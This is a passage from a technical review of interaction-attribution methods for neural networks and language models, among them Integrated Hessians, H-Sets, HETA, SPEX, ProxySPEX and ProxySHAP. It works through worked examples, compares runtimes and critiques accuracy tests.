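*Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2024) revisits the need for fine-tuning and develops approximate scores for unmodified encoders. It also confirms that sentence encoders mostly ignore negation, although the 2023 example matched "not ... good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other. A convincing matrix for one pair of sentences is therefore weak evidence about how a model usually behaves.

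Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, apply the method to unmodified CLIP models, with a black image and a sequence of padding tokens as baselines. They assume that the three baseline terms are close to zero, but this assumption is unnecessary because each term can be measured with one run of the model. If the similarity is 0.30, the two terms with one baseline are 0.15 each, and the term with both is 0.18, then even with perfect integration the scores add up to 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.18 = 0.18, not 0.30. A completeness check should compare the sum of the scores with this four-point difference.

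### The study of human gaze

In 1999, Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide found that people who hear "The boy will eat" look towards a cake in the scene before anyone mentions it. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tests whether CLIP's interaction scores follow the same pattern, using the original 18 scenes, each paired with a verb that fits only one object ("eat") and a verb that fits several ("move").

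For each scene, they added up the scores between the words so far and each object's image patches, set negative values to zero, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Their measure was the target object's score minus the average score of the other objects. Before the object was named, the restrictive verb raised this measure by 0.267 across four CLIP models, and the effect was significant in each model. Once the object was named, the difference fell to 0.033. A complete run took 2 to 10 minutes on GPUs with 48 GB of memory.

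The result depends on how the researchers processed the scores. Without normalisation, none of the four models showed a significant effect, and of the four treatments tried, only setting negative values to zero produced one in every model. The researchers excluded a fifth model because its scores for the target were already negative at the verb. The study is some evidence that positive CLIP scores track associations between words and objects, but it does not validate the negative scores, which are necessary for completeness.

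### Why the factorisation fails for shared layers

Using the same weights for both inputs is harmless, as Siamese encoders show. The factorisation fails when a network processes the inputs together. A single unit is enough to see this. Let $f=\varphi(w\cdot x+v\cdot y)$, where φ is an activation function. Then

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}=w_i\,v_j\,\varphi''(w\cdot x+v\cdot y)$$

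The factor φ″ depends on x and y together, so the integral no longer splits. φ″ is also a real second derivative, and ordinary differentiation gives zero for it with ReLU.

A language model mixes the tokens of a prompt from its first attention layer onwards, so the method cannot score pairs of tokens within a prompt. Even with separate encoders, applying a sigmoid or softmax to the similarity breaks the factorisation, so the analyst should explain the raw similarity.

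### Computing only selected rows

Where the factorisation fails, the next saving is to compute second derivatives for only a few features. *H-Sets* does this for image classifiers. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, but one Hessian-vector product gives all the second derivatives that involve a chosen one. The method uses these rows to collect groups of interacting pixels:

1. An image segmentation model divides the image into regions, and Integrated Gradients scores every pixel.
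2. The highest-scoring pixel in a region becomes the seed, and the code computes its Hessian row at the real image.
3. Pixels whose entries exceed 0.5 join the set, up to 2,000 for ImageNet photographs and 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs.
4. If the set is not full, the search continues from the pixels it has just found.
5. The procedure moves on to other regions until it has five sets.

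This selection misses many interactions. The threshold keeps only positive entries, so pixels that weaken each other's effect are never grouped into a set. The Hessian at the real image also misses interactions wherever the output is flat.

To score a set, the method draws random subsets T of its pixels. For each one, it averages the absolute slope along a direction $\hat a_T$ that changes only those pixels:

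$$\int_0^1\bigl|\nabla f\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)\cdot\hat a_T\bigr|\,dt$$

The set's score is the sum of these averages. *H-Sets* calls this an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, another name for the synergy function in the section on choosing a score. But the synergy function subtracts the effects of smaller groups, while this sum adds them. For $f=x_1+x_2$, which has no interaction, using each nonempty subset once gives the set {1, 2} a score of $1+1+\sqrt2\approx3.41$, although the output changes by only 2. The scores therefore measure how sensitive the output is to a group of pixels, so a high score does not show that the pixels interact.

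### Results and runtimes on ImageNet and CUB

The main test, ROAD, removes the highest-scoring pixels, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels and measures how much the classifier's performance drops. A higher ROAD score is better. Sparsity is measured by a Gini index, which is 1 when a single input has all the attribution. The table also includes Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares activations with those for a reference image.

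| Data and network | H-Sets, ROAD | Integrated Gradients, ROAD | DeepLIFT, ROAD | H-Sets, sparsity | H-Sets, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 23.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 16.1 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 17.2 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 46.5 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 25.0 |
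| CUB, ResNet | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 18.5 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 31.0 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 17.4 |

H-Sets had the highest ROAD score for all eight combinations in the paper's main comparison, which included Integrated Gradients and four other methods. DeepLIFT, which uses no second derivatives, appears only in the supplement, where it scored higher than H-Sets on two ImageNet networks.

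The high sparsity results largely from the settings. Five sets of 2,000 inputs cover at most 6.6% of an image. If all other inputs score zero, the Gini index is at least 0.93, whichever inputs the method picks. Raising the limit to 5,000 inputs per set lowered the index on ImageNet to 0.85, close to what the same calculation gives.

It is unclear how much the Hessian contributes to the ROAD results, because none of the paper's ablations replaces the Hessian rows with a simpler way of choosing pixels. The ablations vary the seeds, regions, thresholds and set sizes. On MobileNet with ImageNet images, changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 left the score between 0.37 and 0.41. Replacing the Integrated Gradients seeds with random ones mattered more, lowering the ImageNet scores to between 0.17 and 0.32.

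The time grows steadily with the number of sets. With VGG on CUB, one set took 15.8 seconds, five took 25.0 and nine took 35.6, so each extra set added about 2.5 seconds. Integrated Gradients took between 0.08 and 0.27 seconds per image on the same networks.

### The activation function in H-Sets

ReLU's slope jumps at zero. The replacement printed in *H-Sets* doubles the measured curvature, as explained in the section on random noise. The text also presents the replacement's slope as the activation itself. If this were taken literally, an input of 5 would produce an output of about 1 instead of 5.

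The formula credits Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, so anyone reusing it should compare the code with that source. A version without the jump is

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(z+\sqrt{z^2+\tau}\Bigr)$$

Its slope rises once from 0 to 1, so the area under its second derivative is 1, as it should be. At τ = 0.001, its second derivative peaks at the same height as that of SoftPlus with b of about 63.

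The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ from earlier sections is a quick test for any such function. The correct pair score is 0.173. The printed slope gives about 0.35, and the four scores add up to 1.69 instead of 1. A completeness check therefore reveals the error, but H-Sets does not need complete pair scores and uses the Hessian only to compare entries with a threshold.

### What HETA estimates with random vectors

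*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* uses random vectors to measure curvature in decoder-only language models, which generate text from left to right. For each token i, it draws m vectors $r_k$ with random entries of +1 and −1 in that token's coordinates and zeros elsewhere. It multiplies each by the Hessian of the target token's log-probability and averages the size of the result:

$$S_i=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\bigl\lVert\Pi_i\,H\,r_k\bigr\rVert_1$$

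Here $\Pi_i$ keeps only token i's coordinates, and the double bars denote the sum of the entries' absolute values. The product $Hr_k$ contains information about how token i interacts with every other token, but $\Pi_i$ discards it. The remaining entries come from the block of the Hessian in which both derivatives are with respect to token i.

The function $f=a_1b_1+2a_2b_2$ from the section on time and memory shows the effect. Its only nonzero second derivatives are between token a and token b, so both tokens get $S_i=0$, although together they account for the whole output. HETA also evaluates the Hessian only at the real input, with no path or baseline, so $S_i$ measures a token's local sensitivity and cannot serve as an interaction score.

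The paper's appendix defines $S_i$ differently, as the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the token's Hessian rows. This sum would include interactions but still merge them into one number per token. The random vectors do not estimate it even within the token's own block, however large m is, because terms with different signs partly cancel. The average result is about 80 times smaller than the sum of absolute values for a row of 4,096 equal entries, and equal to it for a row with a single nonzero entry.

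The final attribution combines $S_i$ with two other quantities:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=M_i\,(0.5\,S_i+0.5\,I_i)$$

$M_i$ measures how much attention flows from token i to the target, and $I_i$ measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the token is masked. All three quantities are nonnegative, so the result cannot show whether a token made the target more or less likely.

### HETA's results, runtime and memory

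The researchers tested HETA on Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-J-6B, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-Medium and Llama-3.1-70B. Its lead over other methods depends strongly on the measure. With GPT-J and a data set of long-range word dependencies, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, which perturbs tokens according to their attribution scores, while the next best method scored 2.05. In an ordinary deletion test with the same model and data, HETA scored 0.60, the next best method 0.59 and Integrated Gradients 0.52.

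A third measure is the share of attribution on the relevant tokens minus the share on an irrelevant passage. All shares add up to 1, so the result must lie between −1 and 1, but the HETA paper reports values between 4.25 and 5.10 for its method.

The ablations suggest that second derivatives help, but less than the other components. Averaged over the four models, one deletion score fell from 0.63 to 0.53 without the Hessian term, to 0.49 without the masking term, and to 0.45 without the attention term.

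To save time, HETA can approximate each token's Hessian block with a matrix of rank 64, or divide the text into 512-token windows with 50% overlap. These are the reported figures for 1,000 examples, or 500 for Llama:

| Model and text length | Full method | Rank 64 and windows |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 1,024 tokens | 310 s, 24.0 GB | 180 s, 16.1 GB |
| GPT-J-6B, 1,024 tokens | 455 s, 53.2 GB | 245 s, 31.7 GB |
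| Phi-3-Medium, 1,024 tokens | 520 s, 47.0 GB | 275 s, 30.2 GB |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 2,048 tokens, last six layers | 1,180 s, 74.5 GB | 620 s, 49.7 GB |

The memory figures are no more reliable than the times discussed in the section on time and memory, since Llama's 16-bit weights alone take up more than 74.5 GB. The paper also describes using fused attention in PyTorch, but the fused kernels do not support second derivatives.

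The approximations would not transfer well to pair scores either. Building a rank-64 matrix from random products takes at least 64 products per token, whereas an exact row of pair scores takes one product per path point. Windows omit interactions between tokens that never share a window, which may be the most interesting ones in a long prompt.

### Random vectors that keep the pairs

Random vectors can estimate pair scores if the code combines the tokens' changes and keeps the whole product. At one path point, write $P_{ij}=\delta_i^{\mathsf T}H\delta_j$ for the value that the exact method would compute for tokens i and j. Give every token a random sign $s_j$ of +1 or −1 and compute a single Hessian-vector product with the combined change:

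$$v=\sum_j s_j\,\delta_j,\qquad p_i=\delta_i^{\mathsf T}Hv=\sum_k P_{ik}\,s_k$$

Multiplying $p_i$ by $s_j$ gives $P_{ij}$ plus terms with random signs that average to zero. One product therefore gives an unbiased but noisy estimate for every pair in the prompt.

Suppose the only nonzero values in token 1's row are $P_{12}=4$ and $P_{13}=1$. With signs (+, +, +), $p_1$ is 5, so the estimates of $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$ are both 5. With signs (+, +, −), $p_1$ is 3, and the estimates are 3 and −3. Averaging the two draws gives the correct values, 4 and 1.

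With m draws, the typical error in a pair is at most $L_i/\sqrt m$, where

$$L_i=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k P_{ik}^2}$$

is the length of token i's row. The code should draw new signs at every path point so that the errors also average out along the path. If the Hessian is roughly constant and one interaction makes up half of its row's length, about 360 products over the whole path measure it to within 10%. For Llama-3.1-8B and 1,000 tokens, they take 3 to 6 minutes, compared with 7 to 14 hours for the exact scores. But if 1,000 interactions in a row are equally strong, the same accuracy takes more than 100,000 products, and the exact method is faster.

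We can use the same products to choose which rows to calculate exactly, because $p_i^2$ averages to $L_i^2$. Ten random vectors at each of 50 path points take 500 products and give a rough length for all 1,000 rows. Calculating the 20 longest rows exactly takes another 1,000 products, for a total time of 13 to 26 minutes. A row can also be long because of the token's own curvature, which will be visible in the exact row.

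This is a safer way to choose rows than using Integrated Gradients scores, which H-Sets uses to choose its seeds. In the exclusive-or example, both features have attributions of zero, so a search that starts from the highest attributions would skip them. The row totals $R_i$, which need only first derivatives, can also miss interactions, because a token's positive interactions with some partners can cancel its negative interactions with others.

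Computing exact rows for 20 tokens still leaves out every pair among the other 980, and many weak interactions can add up to a large effect. In the sentence encoders that Möller and colleagues studied, the strongest 5% of token pairs accounted for 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. Bringing it below 5 points required including at least 78% of all pairs.

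## When to mask inputs instead of differentiating

All the shortcuts so far require the model's weights and at least one derivative, but masking methods only need to run the model forwards. They record the output f(S) for many sets S of kept features, replacing the other features with a neutral stand-in such as a mask token.

Masking needs only forward passes, so it avoids most of the problems in earlier sections. It works even when the network isn't smooth, as with ReLU kinks or switches between experts, so no activation needs replacing. Fused attention and quantised weights work as usual. A forward pass can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them, so it needs little memory beyond the weights.

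Masking does not require access to the model's weights if the provider returns probabilities. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) explained an answer from GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model, using the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" as the output. For longer answers from open models, they measured how probable the original answer was after each masked prompt, so the model did not have to generate new answers.

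### Testing every pair

The most direct approach computes the four-point difference for every pair of features. ArchDetect, from *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020), computes it twice per pair, once with all the other features real and once with all of them masked. Pairs share many of their model runs, so n features take n² + n + 2 runs in total, or about 10,100 for 100 tokens and a million for 1,000.

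ArchDetect also merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. If "not" interacts with "bad" and "bad" with "very", all three words form one group. Tsang and colleagues justify this by noting that every subset of a higher-order interaction is itself an interaction. But pairs can overlap without being part of a higher-order interaction. For example, the method merges the two pairs in $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$, although the function has no three-way interaction.

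Using only two settings saves an enormous number of runs, but it can miss interactions. Suppose a prompt contains a question ($x_3$), two sentences that together give the answer ($x_1$ and $x_2$), and another sentence that repeats the answer ($x_4$):

$$f = x_3\,\max(x_1x_2,\;x_4)$$

Masking $x_1$ or $x_2$ changes nothing when every other input is real, because $x_4$ still gives the answer. When every other input is masked, the prompt contains no question. The four-point difference is therefore zero in both settings, although the two sentences interact whenever the prompt contains the question but not the repetition. Tsang and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that real features do not form special interactions with masked ones. That assumption is risky for long prompts, which often repeat information.

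### Shapley-type indices and their cost

Shapley-type interaction indices average the four-point difference over every setting of the other features:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} w_{|S|}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i,j\})-f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S\cup\{j\})+f(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all features, and the weights w add up to 1 over all the sets S. The indices differ only in these weights. The Banzhaf index gives every set the same weight, the Shapley interaction index gives every set size the same total weight, and the Shapley–Taylor index gives smaller sizes more total weight. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the difference for the first two features is 0 without $x_3$ and 1 with it. Shapley–Taylor weights these two cases by 2/3 and 1/3, so the pair scores 1/3. The pair scores 1/2 under the other two indices, so anyone comparing "Shapley interactions" from two papers has to check which index each one used.

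An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of n features. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) limit exhaustive evaluation to 25 features in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, which requires about 34 million runs. An input of 100 tokens would require about 10³⁰.

Sampling reduces the number of runs but not the number of scores. With n features, there are on the order of n^d groups of up to d features, and each group needs a score. For 100 tokens, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 75 million groups of five. A regression that fits one coefficient per group needs at least as many runs as groups, unless most of the coefficients are zero.

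### SPEX: finding a few groups among many

SPEX is short for Spectral Explainer. It treats the output as a function of the mask m, a list with a 1 for each kept feature and a 0 for each masked one, and writes it as a Fourier sum:

$$f(m)=\sum_k (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k)$$

Here k marks the members of a group, and ⟨m, k⟩ counts how many of them the mask keeps. The coefficient F(k) is added when that count is even and subtracted when it is odd, and it measures how strongly the output follows this pattern. For $x_1x_2$, the coefficients are 1/4 for the empty group, −1/4 for each single feature and 1/4 for the pair. Multiplying the coefficient of a group of size s by (−2)^s gives its Banzhaf index, which for the pair is 1, the same as the four-point difference.

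A prompt of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that those belong to small groups of tokens. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) states that interactions are sparse in this way if none involves more than a certain number of features and the average output does not fall too sharply as masking increases. It also reports that, in practice, a small set of strong interactions dominates the outputs of language models. The first condition already contains much of the conclusion, so the measurements are better evidence of sparsity.

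To find the large coefficients without searching through all the groups, SPEX borrows a technique from digital communications:

1. It chooses masks whose Fourier transform sorts the coefficients into 256 bins and adds up the contents of each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one of them.

2. It repeats the same masks with a certain set of features flipped from kept to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped features.

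3. It reads off the group from the pattern of signs over many such flips. For a single feature among eight, three flips would be enough, because the signs could spell out the feature's number in binary. Groups need more flips, because the signs of their members multiply together.

4. It subtracts the coefficient it has found from every bin that contains it and looks again, since a bin that held two large coefficients may now hold one. Three independent sortings make this more likely to work.

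Smaller coefficients in the same bin can corrupt some of the signs. SPEX therefore takes its flips from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code. At the paper's settings, decoding is certain to succeed if the group's size plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. This guarantee covers a pair with up to three wrong signs, but it covers a group of five only if every sign is correct.

With these settings, Kang and colleagues list 31,488 runs for 93 to 215 features and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a round figure of 20,000 runs for 100 features and groups of up to five. The number of runs grows slowly with text length because the number of bins stays fixed. Keeping it fixed assumes that longer texts do not have a larger number of important interactions.

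### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

The main test was how well the recovered coefficients predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per text, measured by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. DistilBERT classified film reviews. An 8-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining information from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic.

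| Task and input length | SPEX | Single-feature scores | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | Too slow |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | Too slow |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | Too slow |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | Too slow |

The single-feature and all-pairs columns use Banzhaf scores. SPEX does much better than single-feature scores on short inputs, but its lead shrinks on long ones, to only 0.04 on DROP. Either interactions matter less there or SPEX does not find them, and R² does not show which.

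For the longest reviews, which had more than 1,000 words, SPEX found an average of 82 coefficients. These include the coefficients for single words, so most words have no score, but a word without a score may still have an effect.

The closed-model example used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with synonyms changed little, while replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This is good evidence, from natural text, that SPEX found the right words. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever"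 would show whether the failures depended on the combination.

### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to the masked outputs

ProxySPEX replaces the decoding with gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees. It runs the model on random masks and trains the trees to predict the output from the mask. It then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. On film reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. An optional regression refits the kept coefficients to the model's recorded outputs.

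The extraction works upwards from the leaves. At each split, let $v_L$ be a group's coefficient in the branch where the split feature is masked, and $v_R$ its coefficient in the branch where the feature is kept. The group's new coefficient is $(v_L+v_R)/2$, and the group with the split feature added gets $(v_L-v_R)/2$. For example, a tree for $x_1x_2$ splits on $x_1$ and then, if $x_1$ is kept, on $x_2$. The lower split gives 1/2 for the empty group and −1/2 for $x_2$. Combining these with the zero from the other branch gives 1/4 for the empty group, −1/4 for $x_1$, −1/4 for $x_2$ and 1/4 for the pair, as before.

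Trees choose one feature at a time, so they find an interaction easily only if some of its features already help on their own. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues checked this on 20 samples from the same two tasks. When they removed each feature in turn from the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting smaller interactions were also among the strongest.

This condition can hold even when no smaller group has any effect with the rest masked. For example, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ satisfies it perfectly because its Fourier coefficients are the same size for every subset. The difficult case is exclusive-or, where neither feature alone helps to predict the output. Boosted trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten random groups of five features and no smaller groups. SPEX does not depend on smaller groups in this way.

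The main experiments covered four tasks:

- film reviews of 256 to 512 words, with DistilBERT
- HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences
- DROP questions with 256 to 512 words
- captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches, with CLIP

The main text names 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the two question-answering tasks, while the appendix names the 3-billion-parameter model used for SPEX.

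On average, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a regression on single features. On reviews and captions, it matched SPEX with about a tenth as many model runs, which would mean about 2,000 for 100 features. The speedup was smaller, about threefold with DistilBERT and fivefold with CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. With a large language model, the runs take up more of the total time, so the speedup should be closer to tenfold.

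The largest budget in these experiments was 8n log₂ n runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues take the n log n form from the theory of recovering sparse signals but describe it as a heuristic, so it does not guarantee a particular accuracy.

### Correcting the trees' errors

Scores from a fitted model describe that model, not the original. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, point out that such scores can stay wrong even with unlimited runs. Their method, OddSHAP, uses ProxySPEX to choose which groups of features to include in a regression that converges to the correct answer. But OddSHAP estimates single-feature Shapley values, which depend only on odd-sized groups, so it leaves out the even-sized groups that determine the Shapley interaction index of a pair.

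ProxySHAP, developed by Thies and colleagues, approximates the model with trees and computes the trees' interactions exactly. It can then add a correction by estimating the interactions in the difference between the model's output and the trees' prediction. The correction removes the bias but adds noise, which grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the groups. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, it needs far more than $n^{k-1}$ model runs, where $n$ is the number of features and $k$ is the largest group size. In their medium-sized tests, this meant more than 10,000 runs. With 5,000 runs on a 100-token prompt, it is therefore better to leave out the correction and accept some bias.

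ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets, and it extracts interactions from deep trees much faster. In a test on CLIP with 60 to 72 features, ProxySPEX took about ten times as long as uncorrected ProxySHAP and gave worse explanations. The tests included language models, but only on inputs short enough to evaluate every subset. For larger inputs, the exact values used to measure error came from tree models, graph networks and synthetic functions. Nobody can calculate the exact indices for a 1,000-token prompt, so ProxySHAP's error on a prompt of that length is unknown.

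SPEX and ProxySPEX are both available in SHAP-IQ, an open-source library.

### Comparing budgets

For 100 tokens and 50 path points, Integrated Hessians needs 5,000 Hessian-vector products, and ProxySPEX needs about 5,300 forward passes (8n log₂ n). For 1,000 tokens, the figures are 50,000 and about 80,000. By this count, differentiation appears to take slightly less compute.

But by the earlier estimates, one Hessian-vector product takes as long as four to eight forward passes. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier budget for Llama-3.1-8B. It excludes the time spent fitting trees, and for short prompts it assumes batches large enough to keep the GPU busy.

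| Method | Evaluations, 100 tokens | Time | Evaluations, 1,000 tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians, 50 points | 5,000 products | 4–9 minutes | 50,000 products | 7–14 hours |
| ProxySPEX, 8n log₂ n | 5,300 passes | 1 minute | 80,000 passes | 3 hours |
| SPEX, 256 bins | 31,500 passes | 7 minutes | 43,000 passes | 1.5 hours |
| ArchDetect | 10,100 passes | 2 minutes | 1,001,000 passes | 36 hours |

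ProxySPEX is therefore faster than Integrated Hessians at both lengths, and the gap widens if the integral needs more than 50 points. But Integrated Hessians gives a score for every pair of features, while ProxySPEX gives a few hundred coefficients, some of which may belong to groups of three or more features.

Differentiation is faster for narrower questions. On a smooth model, scoring one token's interactions with all 999 others takes 50 products, or 26 to 52 seconds. Computing four-point differences for the same pairs, with all other tokens real, takes 2,000 forward passes, or more than four minutes. If a few strong pairs dominate, the random-sign products from the previous section can find them in 3 to 6 minutes, compared with three hours for ProxySPEX.

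Memory and access can matter more than time. Masking works on any GPU that can run the model, and the runs can be split across machines, but double differentiation may need more memory than the GPU has. On a closed model, masking is the only option, and the cost depends on the provider's prices. Explaining one answer to a 1,000-token prompt with 80,000 runs means sending 80 million tokens.

### Unnatural inputs in both families

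A random mask removes about half the words. For a text of 1,000 words, nearly every mask keeps between 450 and 550, so SPEX and ProxySPEX never test the text with only one or two words missing. Their scores describe how the model handles text with about half its words masked, and a high R² shows only that they describe this well. By default, ProxySHAP samples every number of kept features equally often, so some of its inputs are nearly complete. Four-point differences that leave all other words unmasked stay closest to the actual text.

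The result also depends on what replaces the masked input. For DistilBERT and Llama, SPEX and ProxySPEX used a marker for unknown words, although DistilBERT has its own mask token. Llama, like other left-to-right models, has no learned stand-in for missing words. For images, the researchers blurred the masked regions for one model and set them to zero for another. Any of these replacements can itself affect the model's output, and the scores will include that effect.

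Integrated Hessians has similar problems with its baseline and with points on its path that match no real words. At the middle of the path, every word's embedding is halfway between its original value and the baseline. Masked text at least keeps real words in the unmasked positions. For numerical tables, the path is often more natural. If the baseline age is 30 and the patient is 70, the path passes through 50, an ordinary age, while masking tests only 30 and 70.

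The methods also fail on different functions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if many interactions are important instead of a few. This matters because weak pairs added up to a large effect in the sentence encoders in the previous section. A low R² on new masks is a warning sign. Integrated Hessians does not require sparsity, but it can miss an interaction that lies off the straight path. Masking detects such an interaction in the earlier $\min(x_1,x_2)$ example.

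Baniecki and colleagues compute attributions on masked inputs. This needs gradients at most, so it is useful when the software can differentiate only once. Hessian methods can also group inputs, as the section on time and memory did by treating whole sentences as single features. Grouping is therefore not a reason to prefer masking, although Baniecki and colleagues object that Hessian methods have no natural way to do it.

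### Choosing a method

Masking also takes more runs on longer inputs. For the photographs in the *H-Sets* tests, 8n log₂ n is more than 20 million runs, so masking has to use image regions instead of pixels. In the table, "smooth" includes every activation with a useful second derivative, even squared ReLU.

| Access | Features | Activations | Interactions wanted | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Up to 15 | Any | Any order | Exact Shapley-type index, at most 32,768 runs |
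| Outputs only | 15 to 100 | Any | Pairs | ArchDetect, or ProxySHAP for an average over settings |
| Outputs only | 100 to 1,000 | Any | Any order | Uncorrected ProxySHAP or ProxySPEX; SPEX if the trees fit poorly |
| Weights | Up to a few hundred table columns | Smooth, or ReLU replaced by SoftPlus | Pairs | Integrated Hessians |
| Weights | Up to 1,000 tokens | Smooth | A few tokens with all others | Hessian-vector products for those tokens |
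| Weights | Up to 1,000 tokens | Smooth | Strongest pairs | Random-sign products, then exact rows |
| Weights | Up to 1,000 tokens | Smooth | Every pair, including weak ones | Integrated Hessians |
| Weights | Up to 1,000 tokens | ReLU or expert routing | Pairs | Masking |
| Weights | Up to 1,000 tokens | Any | Groups of three or more | Masking |
| Weights | Individual pixels | Smooth, or ReLU with a smooth replacement | Pairs with chosen pixels | Selected Hessian rows |
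| Weights of two separate encoders | Any number | Any without jumps | Between the two inputs | Integrated Jacobians |

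## Checking that the scores describe the original model

Integrated Hessians scores can mislead in three ways. The sum over path points may approximate the integral poorly, the smoothed network may behave differently from the original, and even an exact score may not measure what the analyst wanted to know. A very small network is enough to show why each problem needs its own test.

### One example of each error

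Let $x_1$ be 1 if the word "not" is present and 0 if a neutral stand-in replaces it, and let $x_2$ do the same for "bad". The network

$$f = -x_1 - 3x_2 + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

has the outputs from the introduction: −1 for "not" alone, −3 for "bad" alone and +1 for "not bad". With SoftPlus at b = 100 and an accurate integral, the pair entry is 0.866. The self terms are 0.634 for "not" and −1.366 for "bad".

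With only 50 midpoints, the pair entry falls to 0.745. Both usual convergence tests detect the error, because the completeness gap is 46% and the score changes when the analyst adds points.

Neither test detects oversmoothing. At b = 1 the scores still add up to exactly 1, but the pair entry is only about 0.30. Running the same four masked inputs through the original and smoothed networks does reveal oversmoothing. The four-point difference is 5 in the original network and 4.93 in the smoothed one at b = 100, but only 1.20 at b = 1. The same comparison works for other changes to a model, such as frozen expert routing or a different numerical precision.

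More points and a larger b will not remove the remaining discrepancy. The two pair entries add up to 1.73, while the four-point difference is 5. "Not" has a positive self term, yet on its own it lowers the output by 1. These are correct Integrated Hessians scores, but they don't show what "not" does alone. Only a comparison with masked outputs, or with a function whose interactions are known, reveals this mismatch.

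Two methods can therefore disagree even when neither contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the baseline and the path.

### The remove-and-retrain test

The main accuracy test of Integrated Hessians uses 10 features and 20 weighted pair interactions, as described in the section on choosing a score. Janizek and colleagues adapted it from a test for single features, which removes the most important features from the data and retrains the network. Removing both features of a pair would not work for interactions. In $x_1+x_2+0.1x_3x_4$, the only interaction is between $x_3$ and $x_4$, but removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ reduces accuracy far more.

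To remove an interaction, they therefore left the features unchanged and multiplied the interaction's term in the label by random noise. After each removal, they retrained the network five times and measured its error on held-out data.

The test was run separately for five kinds of interaction: products, maxima, minima, tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ) and cos(xᵢ + xⱼ). On every kind, Integrated Hessians beat all four heuristic methods: the Hessian at the input, ArchDetect, Neural Interaction Detection (which reads interactions from the first layer's weights) and Contextual Decomposition (which splits each layer's activations into parts). Integrated Hessians matched the Shapley Interaction Index and the Shapley–Taylor index.

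The noise multiplies the whole term, though, including any part that comes from one feature alone. For max(1, 3), it multiplies the full value of 3. A method can therefore score well by finding large terms, even if it poorly separates interactions from main effects. The test also checks only the ranking, so it cannot detect that Integrated Hessians assigns half of every product to the self terms.

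### Rank correlations on single inputs

A more direct test appears only in the 2020 preprint. Janizek and colleagues drew five independent, normally distributed features and created two labels, each with a term for all ten pairs:

$$y = 10x_1x_2 - 9x_1x_3 + 8x_1x_4 + \dots - x_4x_5$$

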